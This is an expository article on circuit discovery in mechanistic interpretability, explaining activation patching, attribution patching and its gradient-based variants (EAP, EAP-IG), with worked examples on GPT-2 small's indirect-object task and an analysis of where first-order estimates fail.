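# Gradient-based estimates of component effects in circuit discovery

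## Model components, circuits and the cost of exact testing

Circuit discovery is the search for the small set of components in a neural network that produces a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the insides of trained networks to work out what they compute. To test whether a component matters, researchers usually change its activation (the numbers it outputs on a given input), run the network again and measure how much the behaviour changes. This is slow, because a language model has anywhere from a few hundred to several billion components, depending on how finely one divides it, and each needs its own run. Researchers therefore also estimate all the effects at once from gradients, the derivatives used in training, and rank the components by these estimates. The estimates take little compute but are sometimes badly wrong, and much of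 the research on them concerns when the errors lead to a wrong circuit.

### The transformer as a graph

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation in terms that circuit researchers have widely adopted. Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. An attention layer computes an update from the stream and adds it to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately) then does the same, and the pattern repeats through the layers. Each attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token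 position to another. The layer sums their outputs. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into logits, one score for every possible next token, which the model turns into probabilities.

At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. A late head takes its input from that sum, so every head and MLP in the earlier layers feeds it directly, even from many layers below. The nodes of the resulting graph are the token embeddings at the bottom, the attention heads and MLPs, and the logits at the top. Each edge runs from one node to a later one and represents the first node's contribution to the second node's input. "Component" refers to both nodes and edges, since a researcher can intervene on either.

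GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, is the usual test subject. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in the model. The number is this large partly because each head has three separately counted inputs. The query and key inputs determine which positions the head reads from, and the value input determines what information it copies from them. This gives 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the logits.

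The graph could instead use coarser nodes, such as whole layers, or finer ones, such as individual neurons or each neuron at each token position. In each case, a circuit is a subset of the graph that researchers propose as the mechanism behind a behaviour.

### One patch, step by step

Measuring a component's effect on a behaviour requires expressing that behaviour as a number. The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. In the incomplete sentence "When Mary and John went to the store ...", the correct next word is "Mary". The metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the mean logit difference was 3.56. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

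That sentence is the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt has nearly the same wording but lacks whatever produces the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", so neither Mary nor John appears twice and the model rates the two about equally. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, change it to "Mary", which makes the corrupted prompt an IOI sentence with "John" as its answer. The choice matters because a patch can only reveal components whose activations differ between the two prompts. A head that only signals that some name should come next will appear to have no effect under either corruption.

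Activation patching measures what one component contributes to the difference. Consider head 9.9, meaning head 9 of layer 9, which Wang and colleagues identified as one of three "Name Mover" heads. At the end of the sentence it attends to Mary's name and copies it towards the output. Patching it takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the output of head 9.9.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit difference.
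3. Run the clean prompt again, overwrite the output of head 9.9 with the stored value, let all the later layers recompute, and record the logit difference once more.

The exact effect is the change in the metric between the last two runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write it in a form equivalent to this, for a node *n* and a metric *m*:

*effect(n) = m(clean run with n set to its corrupted value) − m(clean run)*

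If the clean run gave 3.5 and the patched run 2.9, the effect would be −0.6. Kramár and colleagues average the effect over many prompt pairs and rank nodes by the absolute value of the average. This keeps heads that work against the right answer, which have effects of the opposite sign. GPT-2 small has at least two such heads on IOI, 10.7 and 11.10. The logit difference rises when Wang and colleagues patch these heads' direct contribution to the output.

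The researcher patches an edge by replacing a head's output only in the input of one later component, while all other later components still receive the clean value. This distinguishes a head that affects the model's output directly from one that acts through an intermediate component.

An exact test measures a component's effect without approximation, but it may not find the whole circuit. Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 small's heads one at a time on IOI and flagged any head whose effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. Every head they flagged belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, but with logit difference as the metric, they flagged only one of the three Name Movers. They concluded that finding the full circuit had also required path patching, which intervenes on chosen routes between components, and a good deal of manual inspection. A gradient estimate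 that reproduced the exact effects perfectly would miss the same heads.

Two other tasks often appear alongside IOI. The Greater-Than task comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). The model must continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The metric is the probability of valid years minus the probability of invalid ones, and the corrupted prompt replaces "32" with "01". In the docstring task, a small attention-only transformer must supply the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses this task as one of its test cases.

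### Noising, denoising and ablation

The patch on head 9.9 put a corrupted value into a clean run. This is called noising, and it tests whether the behaviour depends on the component. Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run and tests whether that value alone restores the behaviour. Kramár and colleagues use noising, while Zhang and Nanda use denoising and scale the result so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

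Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose a neuron fires only when two earlier heads both supply a signal. Noising either head silences the neuron, so both heads look important. Denoising just one head has no effect, because the other is still corrupted. If one signal is enough to make the neuron fire, the results are reversed. Noising one head has no effect because the other still supplies its signal, while denoising either head restores the output. A ranking based on estimated noising effects will therefore tend to undervalue redundant heads, even if the estimates are accurate.

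Matched prompts are one source of replacement values. Another method, zero ablation, sets an activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the average activation as a constant offset, which zeroing removes. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of reference prompts. Their reference sentences used three unrelated names, and they averaged within each sentence template. The average therefore preserved the information that a head was outputting a name, but not which name.

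Resample ablation replaces an activation with the one from another prompt. When that prompt is the matched corrupted one, the operation is the same as noising. The advantage of resampling is that the model produces the substituted value on some input, whereas it may never produce zero or the mean. Conmy and colleagues prefer resample ablation because more interpretability projects have used it. However, on two toy transformers built to run a known algorithm, their automated search did poorly with corrupted activations and recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros.

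### Faithfulness

Researchers can also apply all of these interventions to many components at once, and they test a finished circuit this way, by ablating everything outside it. In the version that Hanna and colleagues use in their 2024 paper, the model runs on the clean prompt, and each node's input is again a sum over its incoming edges. An edge inside the circuit delivers its source node's output from the current run, while an edge outside delivers the source node's output from the corrupted prompt. If the circuit accounts for the behaviour, the metric should hardly change.

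Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that survives. With *m* for the circuit's score on the metric, *b* for the whole model's score on clean prompts and *b′* for its score on corrupted ones,

*faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)*

A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the model, and 0 means that it does no better than the corrupted run. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same ratio with the fully ablated model as the baseline.

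Earlier papers compared the raw scores. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit has 26 heads. With the other heads mean-ablated, its logit difference fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, so it kept 87 percent of the performance. For Greater-Than, Hanna and colleagues reported a probability difference of 72.7 percent for their circuit and 81.7 percent for the full model. Such percentages are hard to compare across papers because they depend on the baseline. An IOI circuit with a logit difference of 3.10 has a faithfulness of 0.87 if the corrupted prompts score zero. If they score −3.56, as they roughly would when the two names are swapped, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.94.

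### What exhaustive patching costs

Exact testing can reuse the clean and corrupted runs for every component, but it needs a separate patched run for each component on each prompt pair. Testing every edge of GPT-2 small takes 32,491 patched runs per pair, or about 32 million for a dataset of 1,000 pairs, which is the number of IOI sentences in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. This is tedious but possible because the model is small.

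The time needed for exact testing grows faster than the model. Every node connects to all the later ones, so the number of edges rises roughly with the square of the depth. A GPT-2 small with 24 layers instead of 12 would have about 134,000 edges, and each pass would take about twice as long, so the full sweep would take around eight times as long. Mueller and colleagues ran exact edge patching on GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B, and even there they used fewer examples to save time. They report no exact edge results for Gemma-2 2B or Llama-3.1 8B, which are still small by current standards.

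Dividing a model into smaller nodes requires even more forward passes. Kramár and colleagues calculate that a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, has about 2.7 billion neuron nodes, because each of the model's roughly 2.6 million neurons counts once per token position. At a thousand forward passes a second, patching all of these nodes for one prompt pair would take a month. Attribution patching, the basic gradient method, scores them all using two forward passes and one backward pass.

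### What a ranking is for

The most direct way to use the scores is to build the circuit from the edges with the largest absolute scores and drop the rest. In 2024, Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1 to 2 percent of GPT-2 small's edges that still recover at least 85 percent of its performance. To meet that target with the ranking alone, the right few hundred edges must be ranked highest, because no later step will catch a mistake.

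Kramár and colleagues work down the ranking from the top and measure the exact effect of each node, a step they call verification. If the estimate overrates a node, verifying it wastes one forward pass per prompt pair. Underrating is the more serious error, because an important node may rank so low that it is never tested.

A ranking can also guide a search. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC algorithm tries to remove edges one at a time, and they report one case in which the order changed the outcome. Gradient scores could be used to set that order or to remove the least promising edges before the search begins.

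These uses require different things of the scores, so it matters which test a method has passed. One test measures how closely the estimates for single components, or at least the top of the ranking, agree with exact effects. It checks the approximation directly, but it requires the exact sweep that the estimates are meant to avoid, so the evidence comes mostly from small models or small samples of components.

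Methods are also judged by their overlap with a known circuit, but the known circuit is itself uncertain. The IOI circuit has 1,041 edges in Conmy and colleagues' graph, and they warn that circuits found by hand probably include unnecessary edges and miss some important ones. A method can therefore score lower for correctly classifying an edge that the reference circuit gets wrong.

Measuring faithfulness requires no reference circuit, and it tests the components together, which scores for single components cannot do. But mistakes about edges that hardly matter do not lower measured faithfulness, and several different circuits may all pass the test.

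Circuit discovery is repeatable if the same procedure finds the same circuit when the prompts or settings change slightly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models. Repeated extractions on the same kind of prompt returned different sets of edges, but the circuits did the task in functionally interchangeable ways. Two runs that find different edges may therefore both have found a working circuit, so a researcher needs more than one run to claim that a particular edge belongs to the mechanism.

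## The first-order estimate and its errors

Attribution patching (AtP) estimates the effect of patching a component from the slope of the metric at the clean activation, without running the patched model. The error comes from curvature in the metric between the clean and corrupted activations, so the estimate is good when the metric is nearly linear over that range.

### From a patch to a slope

Take one component on the clean prompt. Let *a* be its clean activation, *a′* its corrupted activation, and *M(x)* the metric when the component outputs *x* and all later layers recompute. The exact effect is *M(a′) − M(a)*. A Taylor expansion rewrites *M(a′)* as the value at *a*, plus the slope times the distance, plus terms in higher powers of the distance:

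*M(a′) = M(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇M(a) + higher-order terms*

Dropping the higher-order terms and subtracting *M(a)* leaves the estimate:

*estimate = (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)*

The gradient *∇M(a)* has one entry for each number in the activation, which is the rate at which the metric changes with that number. The dot product multiplies each number's change by its rate and adds the results. Suppose a two-number activation moves from (2, 1) to (1, 3) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.1). The changes are −1 and 2, so the estimate is −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3.

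This is the estimate for noising. Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, which named the method, uses denoising and so takes the gradient at the corrupted activation. The algebra is the same, but the two gradients can differ greatly.

### Three passes for every component

A forward pass on the clean prompt gives *a* for every component, and a forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives every *a′*. The gradients come from one backward pass through the clean run. Backpropagation starts at the metric and works down through the layers, using the chain rule to get each layer's derivatives from those of the layers above it. Attribution patching keeps these derivatives, which training uses only to compute the gradients of the weights.

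Components don't need separate runs because each gradient measures the effect of a small change to the same unpatched run. The gradient for an early head includes the head's influence through later heads and MLPs, since the chain rule sums over all routes to the output. After the three passes, each score takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum.

Nanda estimates how much compute attribution patching saves on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads. On a 100-token prompt, patching each head at each position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass uses about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, or 30,000 times less compute. Nanda concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, because a careful researcher could patch whole heads first and split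 only the important ones by position.

The estimates are also additive within a layer, which exact effects generally are not. An attention layer's estimate is the sum of its heads' estimates, and a head's estimate is the sum over token positions. Adding estimates across layers would count some of the influence twice, because a head in layer 7, for example, acts partly through the heads in layer 8.

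### Scoring edges

For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, the estimate multiplies the change in *u*'s output by the gradient at *v*'s input:

*estimate(u → v) = (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · gradient of the metric with respect to v's input*

This gradient measures only the influence that passes through *v*. Nanda suggests imagining a copy of the residual stream that only *v* reads, and differentiating with respect to that copy.

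Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used this formula to build a circuit discovery method called edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP scores every edge and keeps the *k* edges with the largest absolute scores. It still needs only one backward pass. The input to *v* is the sum of what its incoming edges carry, so those edges all share one gradient. In GPT-2 small, the 32,491 edge scores are therefore computed from 157 output changes (one for each head and MLP, and one for the embeddings) and 445 input gradients (three for each head, one for each MLP and one for the logits).

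The number of dot products needed to combine the vectors grows with the square of the number of nodes. Kramár and colleagues calculate that in Pythia 2.8B this step already takes more compute than obtaining the vectors, even with each MLP layer as a single node.

### Origins in pruning

Researchers used the product of activation and gradient to shrink networks before they used it to interpret them. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) wanted to remove feature maps, the output channels of an image network, while keeping the loss (the error that training minimises) as low as possible. Testing each feature map exactly means deleting it and measuring the loss again. VGG-16, a standard image network, has 4,224 feature maps, and their ranking can change after every deletion. Molchanov and colleagues instead estimated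 the change in loss with a first-order expansion. Deleting a feature map changes its activation *h* by −*h*, so its score is the absolute value of *h* times the gradient of the loss with respect to *h*. This is attribution patching with zero as the corrupted value.

Optimal Brain Damage (1990), an older pruning method, treats the first-order term as zero and uses the second-order term. Training pushes gradients towards zero, so the first-order term averages almost zero over the data. Molchanov and colleagues pointed out that the term still varies between examples, and that taking absolute values preserves this variation. If the terms follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. Molchanov and colleagues ignored the higher-order remainder mainly because calculating it required a lot of computation.

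Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, applied the same score to attention heads. They multiplied each head's output by a switch, 1 for present and 0 for removed, and averaged the absolute derivative of the loss with respect to the switch. By the chain rule, that derivative equals the head's output times the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. Removing the lowest-scoring heads first, they cut 20 percent of the heads from a translation model and 40 percent from the language model BERT with no noticeable harm. This order gave better results than one based on exact tests of single heads, even though those tests measure the effect of removing each head more accurately.

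*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) used the head score for interpretability in a case study of a 66-billion-parameter model. Unlike the pruning scores, Nanda's version uses a replacement value from a matched prompt instead of zero, and a metric for one behaviour instead of the overall loss.

### Nanda's case for linearity

A patch is a small, local change, Nanda argues, and a smooth function looks straight over a short distance. If the two prompts differ in one detail, most activations barely change, and a single head contributes only a small part of the residual stream. Transformers also have few places where the metric can bend. Nanda lists five:

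- the softmax that turns attention scores into weights adding up to 1
- the activation functions inside the MLPs
- the multiplication of attention weights by values
- layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which rescales the residual stream before a component reads it
- the final softmax that turns logits into probabilities

The argument does not cover large patches. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates tracked exact effects well for head outputs but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP.

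LayerNorm causes some of the error in the first-order estimate. In a simplified example, the residual stream has only two numbers, and normalisation divides it by its length. Patching replaces the clean stream, (1, 0), with the corrupted stream, (0, 1). The true normalised result is (0, 1), but the linear approximation gives (1, 1). Lengthening or shortening a vector does not change its normalised form, so the derivative in the vector's own direction is zero and the approximation leaves the first number at 1.

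Nanda suggests treating the length as a constant, which gives the right answer here. Kramár and colleagues worked through the same geometry and found that a fixed length helps when the two vectors are equally long and, apart from some unusual cases, when they are more than 60 degrees apart. It mostly hurts when the vectors are close together, as they are when the patch changes only one head or neuron.

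The estimate can also miss features that matter only in combination. A Name Mover head, for example, needs information about both which name is repeated and where the names are. If the prompts differ in both respects, correcting only one may do nothing, and a gradient measures the effect of changing one activation while the rest stay fixed. Patching a single activation exactly also fails here, which Nanda takes as a sign that the researcher should choose a better prompt pair. More generally, Nanda argues that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching also fails.

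Nanda also speculates about where the approximation should work. He expects it to do well near the end of a circuit, in heads that move information between positions, and for moderate changes, such as an attention weight going from 0.3 to 0.7. He expects it to do badly in circuits that pass through many MLPs and when an important attention weight starts very close to 0 or 1. The last case is a problem for the general argument, because an exact patch handles it easily.

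### Saturation

When only one attention score *s* varies, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−s), which is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Suppose the metric is 3·sigmoid(*s*) and patching a query lowers *s* from 4 to −1.

The attention weight falls from 0.982 to 0.269 and the metric from 2.95 to 0.81, so the exact effect is about −2.14. The slope of the metric at *s* = 4 is 3 × 0.982 × 0.018, or about 0.053. Multiplying the slope by the change of −5 in *s* gives an estimate of about −0.26, one eighth of the exact effect. A component with an accurately estimated effect of −0.5 would rank above this one, even though its effect is much smaller.

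Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia-12B with a prompt that asks for the country of a given city. Many of the important nodes that the method ranked far too low were queries and keys whose patches substantially changed an attention weight.

At the corrupted activation, *s* = −1, the slope is 0.59, so the estimated effect of a clean-into-corrupted patch is +2.95, compared with an exact effect of +2.14. This overestimate is a less serious error than an underestimate. But taking the gradient at the corrupted activation does not always prevent underestimates. If the attention weight is close to zero on the corrupted prompt, the curve is flat there, and the estimate is again too small.

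### Metrics that are flat at the clean run

Some metrics make every estimate zero. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, with the unmodified model's output as the reference. Conmy and colleagues recommended this metric for their ACDC algorithm. They found it the simplest and most robust across tasks, though it did less well on the docstring task. It also does not require the researcher to specify right and wrong answers.

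KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions match. On the clean run, before any patch, the model's output is compared with itself, so the divergence is at its minimum. As Syed and colleagues point out, all gradients are zero there, so attribution patching gives every component a score of zero.

Suppose the clean model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and "John" 0.2, and a patch changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence from the clean output rises from 0 to about 0.09. But the divergence is at its minimum at the clean run, so its slope there is zero and the first-order estimate of the patch's effect is also zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used each task's own metric, such as the logit difference, which has no minimum at the clean run.

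KL divergence becomes usable when at least some of the gradients are taken at other points. EAP-IG, the method of Hanna and colleagues, also uses gradients at points between the clean and corrupted values, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) combines it with KL divergence. This is useful because many tests of finished circuits also use KL divergence, so the ranking and the test measure the same thing.

Even when the gradient isn't zero, some metrics suit a linear estimate better than others. The logit difference is close to linear in the final residual stream. Nanda advises against raw probabilities, since a patch that recovers half of a difference in log probability may barely change the probability.

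### Cancellation between routes

A component can influence the metric in several ways at once. A head may push directly towards the right answer and also alter later heads so that they push against it. Suppose the direct effect is +1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.10. If the estimate gets the direct effect right but puts the indirect effect at −0.99, which is 10 percent too large, the estimated total is 0.01, which is 90 percent too small. The same error in the other direction would give 0.19, almost double the true value.

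The approximation is reasonably good on both routes, but its errors scale with the size of the separate parts, while the ranking depends on the small difference between them.

To check for this, Kramár and colleagues divided each node's direct effect by its total effect, which gives 10 in the example above. The median ratio was 0.77 for neurons in Pythia-12B with any direct effect. Among the three neurons with the worst omissions that one of their corrections fixed, two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused the omission, it must have been between indirect routes.

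Edge scores reveal some of this cancellation. If a head's outgoing edges have large scores of opposite sign, a researcher can see both, even when the head's overall score is near zero. The effects of an edge into an intermediate component can still cancel further downstream.

### Averaging over prompts

The balance between routes depends on the prompt, so averaging over a dataset makes cancellation between them less of a problem. But averaging can also cancel effects across prompts. Suppose one head has an effect of +0.5 on half the prompt pairs and −0.5 on the other half, while a second head has an effect of −0.3 on all of them. Averaging before taking absolute values gives scores of 0 and 0.3. Taking absolute values first gives 0.5 and 0.3, which reverses the ranking.

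Syed and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues both take absolute values before averaging their estimates. Michel and colleagues found this crucial for pruning heads, because large positive and negative contributions otherwise cancelled out. Kramár and colleagues measured how often the exact effects cancel on IOI with the ratio

*cancellation = 1 − |sum of effects| / sum of |effects|*

This is 0 when a component's effects all go in the same direction and 1 when they cancel completely. They report that cancellation is frequent and worry that, combined with errors in the estimates, it could hide important nodes. They did not measure how much their choice improves the ranking.

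Taking absolute values before averaging prevents random variation from cancelling out. By Molchanov and colleagues' calculation, a component whose estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 would score about 0.4, outranking a component that reliably contributes 0.3. The score also has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a Name Mover from a head that works against the right answer.

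Whether to average or take absolute values first depends on what the researcher wants to find. Averaging first favours components that push the behaviour consistently in one direction. Taking absolute values first also finds components that help on some prompts and hurt on others. This second order is more cautious when exact tests will follow, because those tests can remove components whose effects were overestimated.

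### The size of the error

The terms that the estimate leaves out have a definite form. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write *δ* for the change in activation, *a′ − a*, and split the error in two:

*exact effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)*

Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of the metric's second derivatives with respect to the activation. *δᵀHδ* measures how quickly the slope changes at the clean activation in the direction of the patch. If the metric has no curvature in that direction, this term is zero. The remainder *Φ(δ)* covers everything else, including changes in the curvature between the clean and patched activations.

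To limit the remainder, Zhang and Wang assume that the metric has continuous second derivatives along the line from *a* to *a′*, and that the Hessian does not change too fast. More precisely, there must be a finite constant *L₃* such that, after a fraction *t* of the patch, the Hessian differs from its starting value by at most *L₃t‖δ‖*, where *‖δ‖* is the length of *δ*. It follows that

*|Φ(δ)| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³ / 6*

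The quadratic term grows with the square of the patch size, and this bound grows with the cube. A nonzero quadratic term is therefore larger than the bound when the patch is small enough.

They use it to define a reliability score, which compares the leading error with the estimate:

*R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|estimate|)*

Despite the name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. When *R* is near 1, the curvature could cancel the estimate or double it. The score can be computed without the exact effect, but it needs the second derivative along each component's own patch, which the original backward pass does not provide.

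A second quantity, *α*, compares the largest possible remainder with the quadratic term:

*α = L₃‖δ‖³ / (3|δᵀHδ|)*

The relative error, |exact effect − estimate| / |estimate|, then differs from *R* by at most *αR*. When *α* is below 1, this gives useful limits on both sides:

*(1 − α)R ≤ relative error ≤ (1 + α)R*

In the saturation example, *δ* is −5 and the second derivative at *s* = 4 is about −0.051, so *δᵀHδ* is about −1.28. The quadratic term is half of that, −0.64, which is more than twice the estimate of −0.26 in magnitude, so *R* is about 2.4. The score correctly marks the estimate as untrustworthy but understates the relative error, which is about 7.1. The patch is so large that the remainder, about −1.24, exceeds the quadratic term in magnitude. With *L₃* at about 0.096 along this path, *α* is about 3.1. The lower limit on the relative error is then negative, and so uninformative,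 while the upper limit is nearly 10.

Cancellation also produces a high *R*. If the whole error of 0.09 in the earlier example comes from the quadratic term, *R* is 0.09 divided by 0.01, or 9. But a component with almost no effect can have an equally high *R*, because its estimate is also tiny. For estimates near zero, Zhang and Wang recommend checking the absolute error. With KL divergence at the clean run, every estimate is exactly zero, so *R* is undefined.

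The smoothness assumption holds for softmax and for the common activation functions GELU and SiLU. It also holds for LayerNorm if its input has some variance. It can fail for ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a ReLU neuron's input goes from −1 to 3, its output rises from 0 to 3, but the estimate and the quadratic term are both zero because the slope and curvature are zero at the start.

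Zhang and Wang checked the bound by measuring the Hessian's action at three points along each patch. The resulting bound on the remainder held for 82 percent of head–prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95 percent in Gemma-2-2B. The failures do not contradict the theorem, because three measurements can miss the place where the curvature changes fastest and so underestimate *L₃*. In practice nobody knows the true *L₃*, so a bound calculated this way is not guaranteed to hold.

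### Curvature further downstream

The Hessian in this formula describes the whole path from the component to the metric. It is tempting to look only at the nearest non-linearity, such as a neuron's own activation function, but the chain rule shows why that can mislead. Let *z* be the neuron's input, *f(z)* its output and *g* the function that the rest of the network computes from that output. The second derivative of the metric with respect to *z* is

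*g′(f(z)) · f″(z) + g″(f(z)) · f′(z)²*

The neuron's curvature, *f″*, appears only in the first term. The second term comes from the curvature of everything downstream, *g″*, and can be large even where *f* is linear. The two terms can have opposite signs and partly cancel.

The estimate for an attention head can be wrong because of saturation many layers later. A head adds its output to the residual stream, which is a linear operation. Suppose that output lowers an attention score ten layers later from 4 to −1, as in the saturation example. The estimated effect of the early head is then −0.26, while its exact effect is −2.14, even though nothing near the head is saturated.

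Zhang and Wang compared local and network-level curvature in three models. Network-level curvature was between 2 and 66 times local curvature, and the correlation between them was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with local curvature left errors above 750 percent, larger than the errors without correction.

They conclude that earlier remedies based on local non-linearities, including the one from Kramár and colleagues, are incomplete. That is fair in general, but the comparison used the second derivative of an activation function, whereas Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention softmax exactly for queries and keys. A query feeds directly into that softmax, so the nearest non-linearity may well be the one that matters. For a head's output, no non-linearity is such an obvious candidate.

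Depth should matter too, since an early component has more layers after it that can make the metric respond nonlinearly. In GPT-2, Zhang and Wang's median estimate of *L₃* fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, which fits Nanda's expectation that the approximation works best near the end of a network. The estimate did not decline steadily in Gemma-2-2B, so depth alone is a poor guide to whether a component's estimated effect is reliable. The errors are also very uneven. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components account for 80 percent of the total test error on GPT-2.

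## Methods that correct the first-order estimate

Attribution patching uses only the slope of the metric at the clean activation, while the exact effect depends on the average slope between the clean and patched activations. Researchers have tried to correct for this difference by sampling more slopes, recomputing the attention softmax, adding a term for curvature, and changing how gradients pass backwards through the network. Some of these scores estimate the exact effect better, while others measure something different, such as a component's share of the change in the metric when the whole prompt is changed.

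Two small examples help distinguish these methods. The first is the saturated attention weight from the previous section, where the metric is 3·sigmoid(*s*) and a patch lowers *s* from 4 to −1. The exact effect is −2.14, and the first-order estimate is −0.26.

In the other example, the metric is the product of two activations, *x* and *y*. The corrupted prompt changes *x* from 2 to 0 and *y* from 3 to 0. Patching either one alone takes the product from 6 to 0, so each has an exact effect of −6, which the first-order estimate matches. But patching both together also changes the metric by −6, so the separate effects add up to twice the joint effect.

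### Averaging gradients along a path

The exact effect of patching one component can be written as an integral along the straight line from its clean activation *a* to its corrupted activation *a′*:

*exact effect = (a′ − a) · ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + t(a′ − a)) dt*

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 to score a network's inputs, approximates an integral of this kind by averaging the gradient at several points. In the sigmoid example, five equal steps have their midpoints at *s* = 3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The slopes there are 0.085, 0.210, 0.447, 0.705 and 0.705, and their average is 0.431. Multiplying this by the change of −5 gives −2.15, which is almost exactly right.

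Path averaging can take more compute than exact patching if it is done separately for every component. Zhang and Wang calculate that ten steps for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B take 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Patching the same heads exactly takes 1,024 forward passes. Path averaging therefore saves compute only if many components share the same runs.

EAP-IG, the method of Hanna and colleagues, shares the runs by interpolating the input. It blends the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, runs the model on each blend, and collects the gradients for all edges at once. With *e* for the clean embeddings and *e′* for the corrupted ones, the score is

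*score(u → v) = (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (1/m) Σ gₖ*

where *gₖ* is the gradient at *v*'s input when the model runs on *e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)*, for *k* from 1 to *m*. Hanna and colleagues use *m* = 5, so the blends are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent clean. The last blend is the clean prompt itself, so one step gives ordinary EAP. Five steps need five backward passes and six forward passes, one for each blend and one for the corrupted prompt. No actual text corresponds to the intermediate blends, and the two prompts must have the same number of tokens for their embeddings to line up.

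Five steps is few for integrated gradients, whose inventors recommended between 20 and 300. Hanna and colleagues suggest that an accurate integral may not matter much for finding circuits. They also point out that a clean and a corrupted prompt are probably closer together than an image and its usual all-black baseline.

With so few steps, the position of the sample points affects the result. If *s* moved in a straight line as the prompt changed, EAP-IG's five blends would put it at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The estimate would be −1.84, compared with −2.15 from midpoints, which take almost the same amount of computation. The estimates differ because the blends include the flat clean end and leave out the corrupted end. Hanna and colleagues also consider a simpler version that averages only the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts. It takes two forward and two backward passes, and here it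 gives −1.61.

EAP-IG does not converge to the exact effect as the number of steps increases, because every component moves at once. In the product example, *y* falls from 3 to 0 while *x* falls from 2 to 0, so the average slope with respect to *x* is 1.5. With many steps, *x* and *y* each score −3. These scores add up to the joint effect of −6, but each is half the effect of patching that activation alone. They are therefore a sensible way to divide the behaviour among components, but they do not correctly predict the results of activation patching.

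### Interpolating a component's own activation

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) keep the input clean and interpolate activations inside the model. Their method, *Sparse Feature Circuits*, uses features from sparse autoencoders as components. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. As Hanna and colleagues present it, the edge score has the same form as in EAP-IG, but *gₖ* comes from a run in which *u*'s activation is set to

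*corrupted value + (k/m)(clean value − corrupted value)*

and the earlier layers stay clean.

This cannot be done for all layers in one run, because changing an early feature also changes the later ones. Marks and colleagues therefore take one sublayer at a time, such as an attention layer or an MLP, and make *m* runs for each. Divided this way, GPT-2 small would have 37 groups: the embeddings, plus an attention layer, an MLP and a point in the residual stream for each of its 12 layers. With *m* = 5, the method would take 185 forward and backward passes, compared with about five for EAP-IG. The number of passes grows with the depth of the model but not with the number of features, which makes the method practical for large dictionaries.

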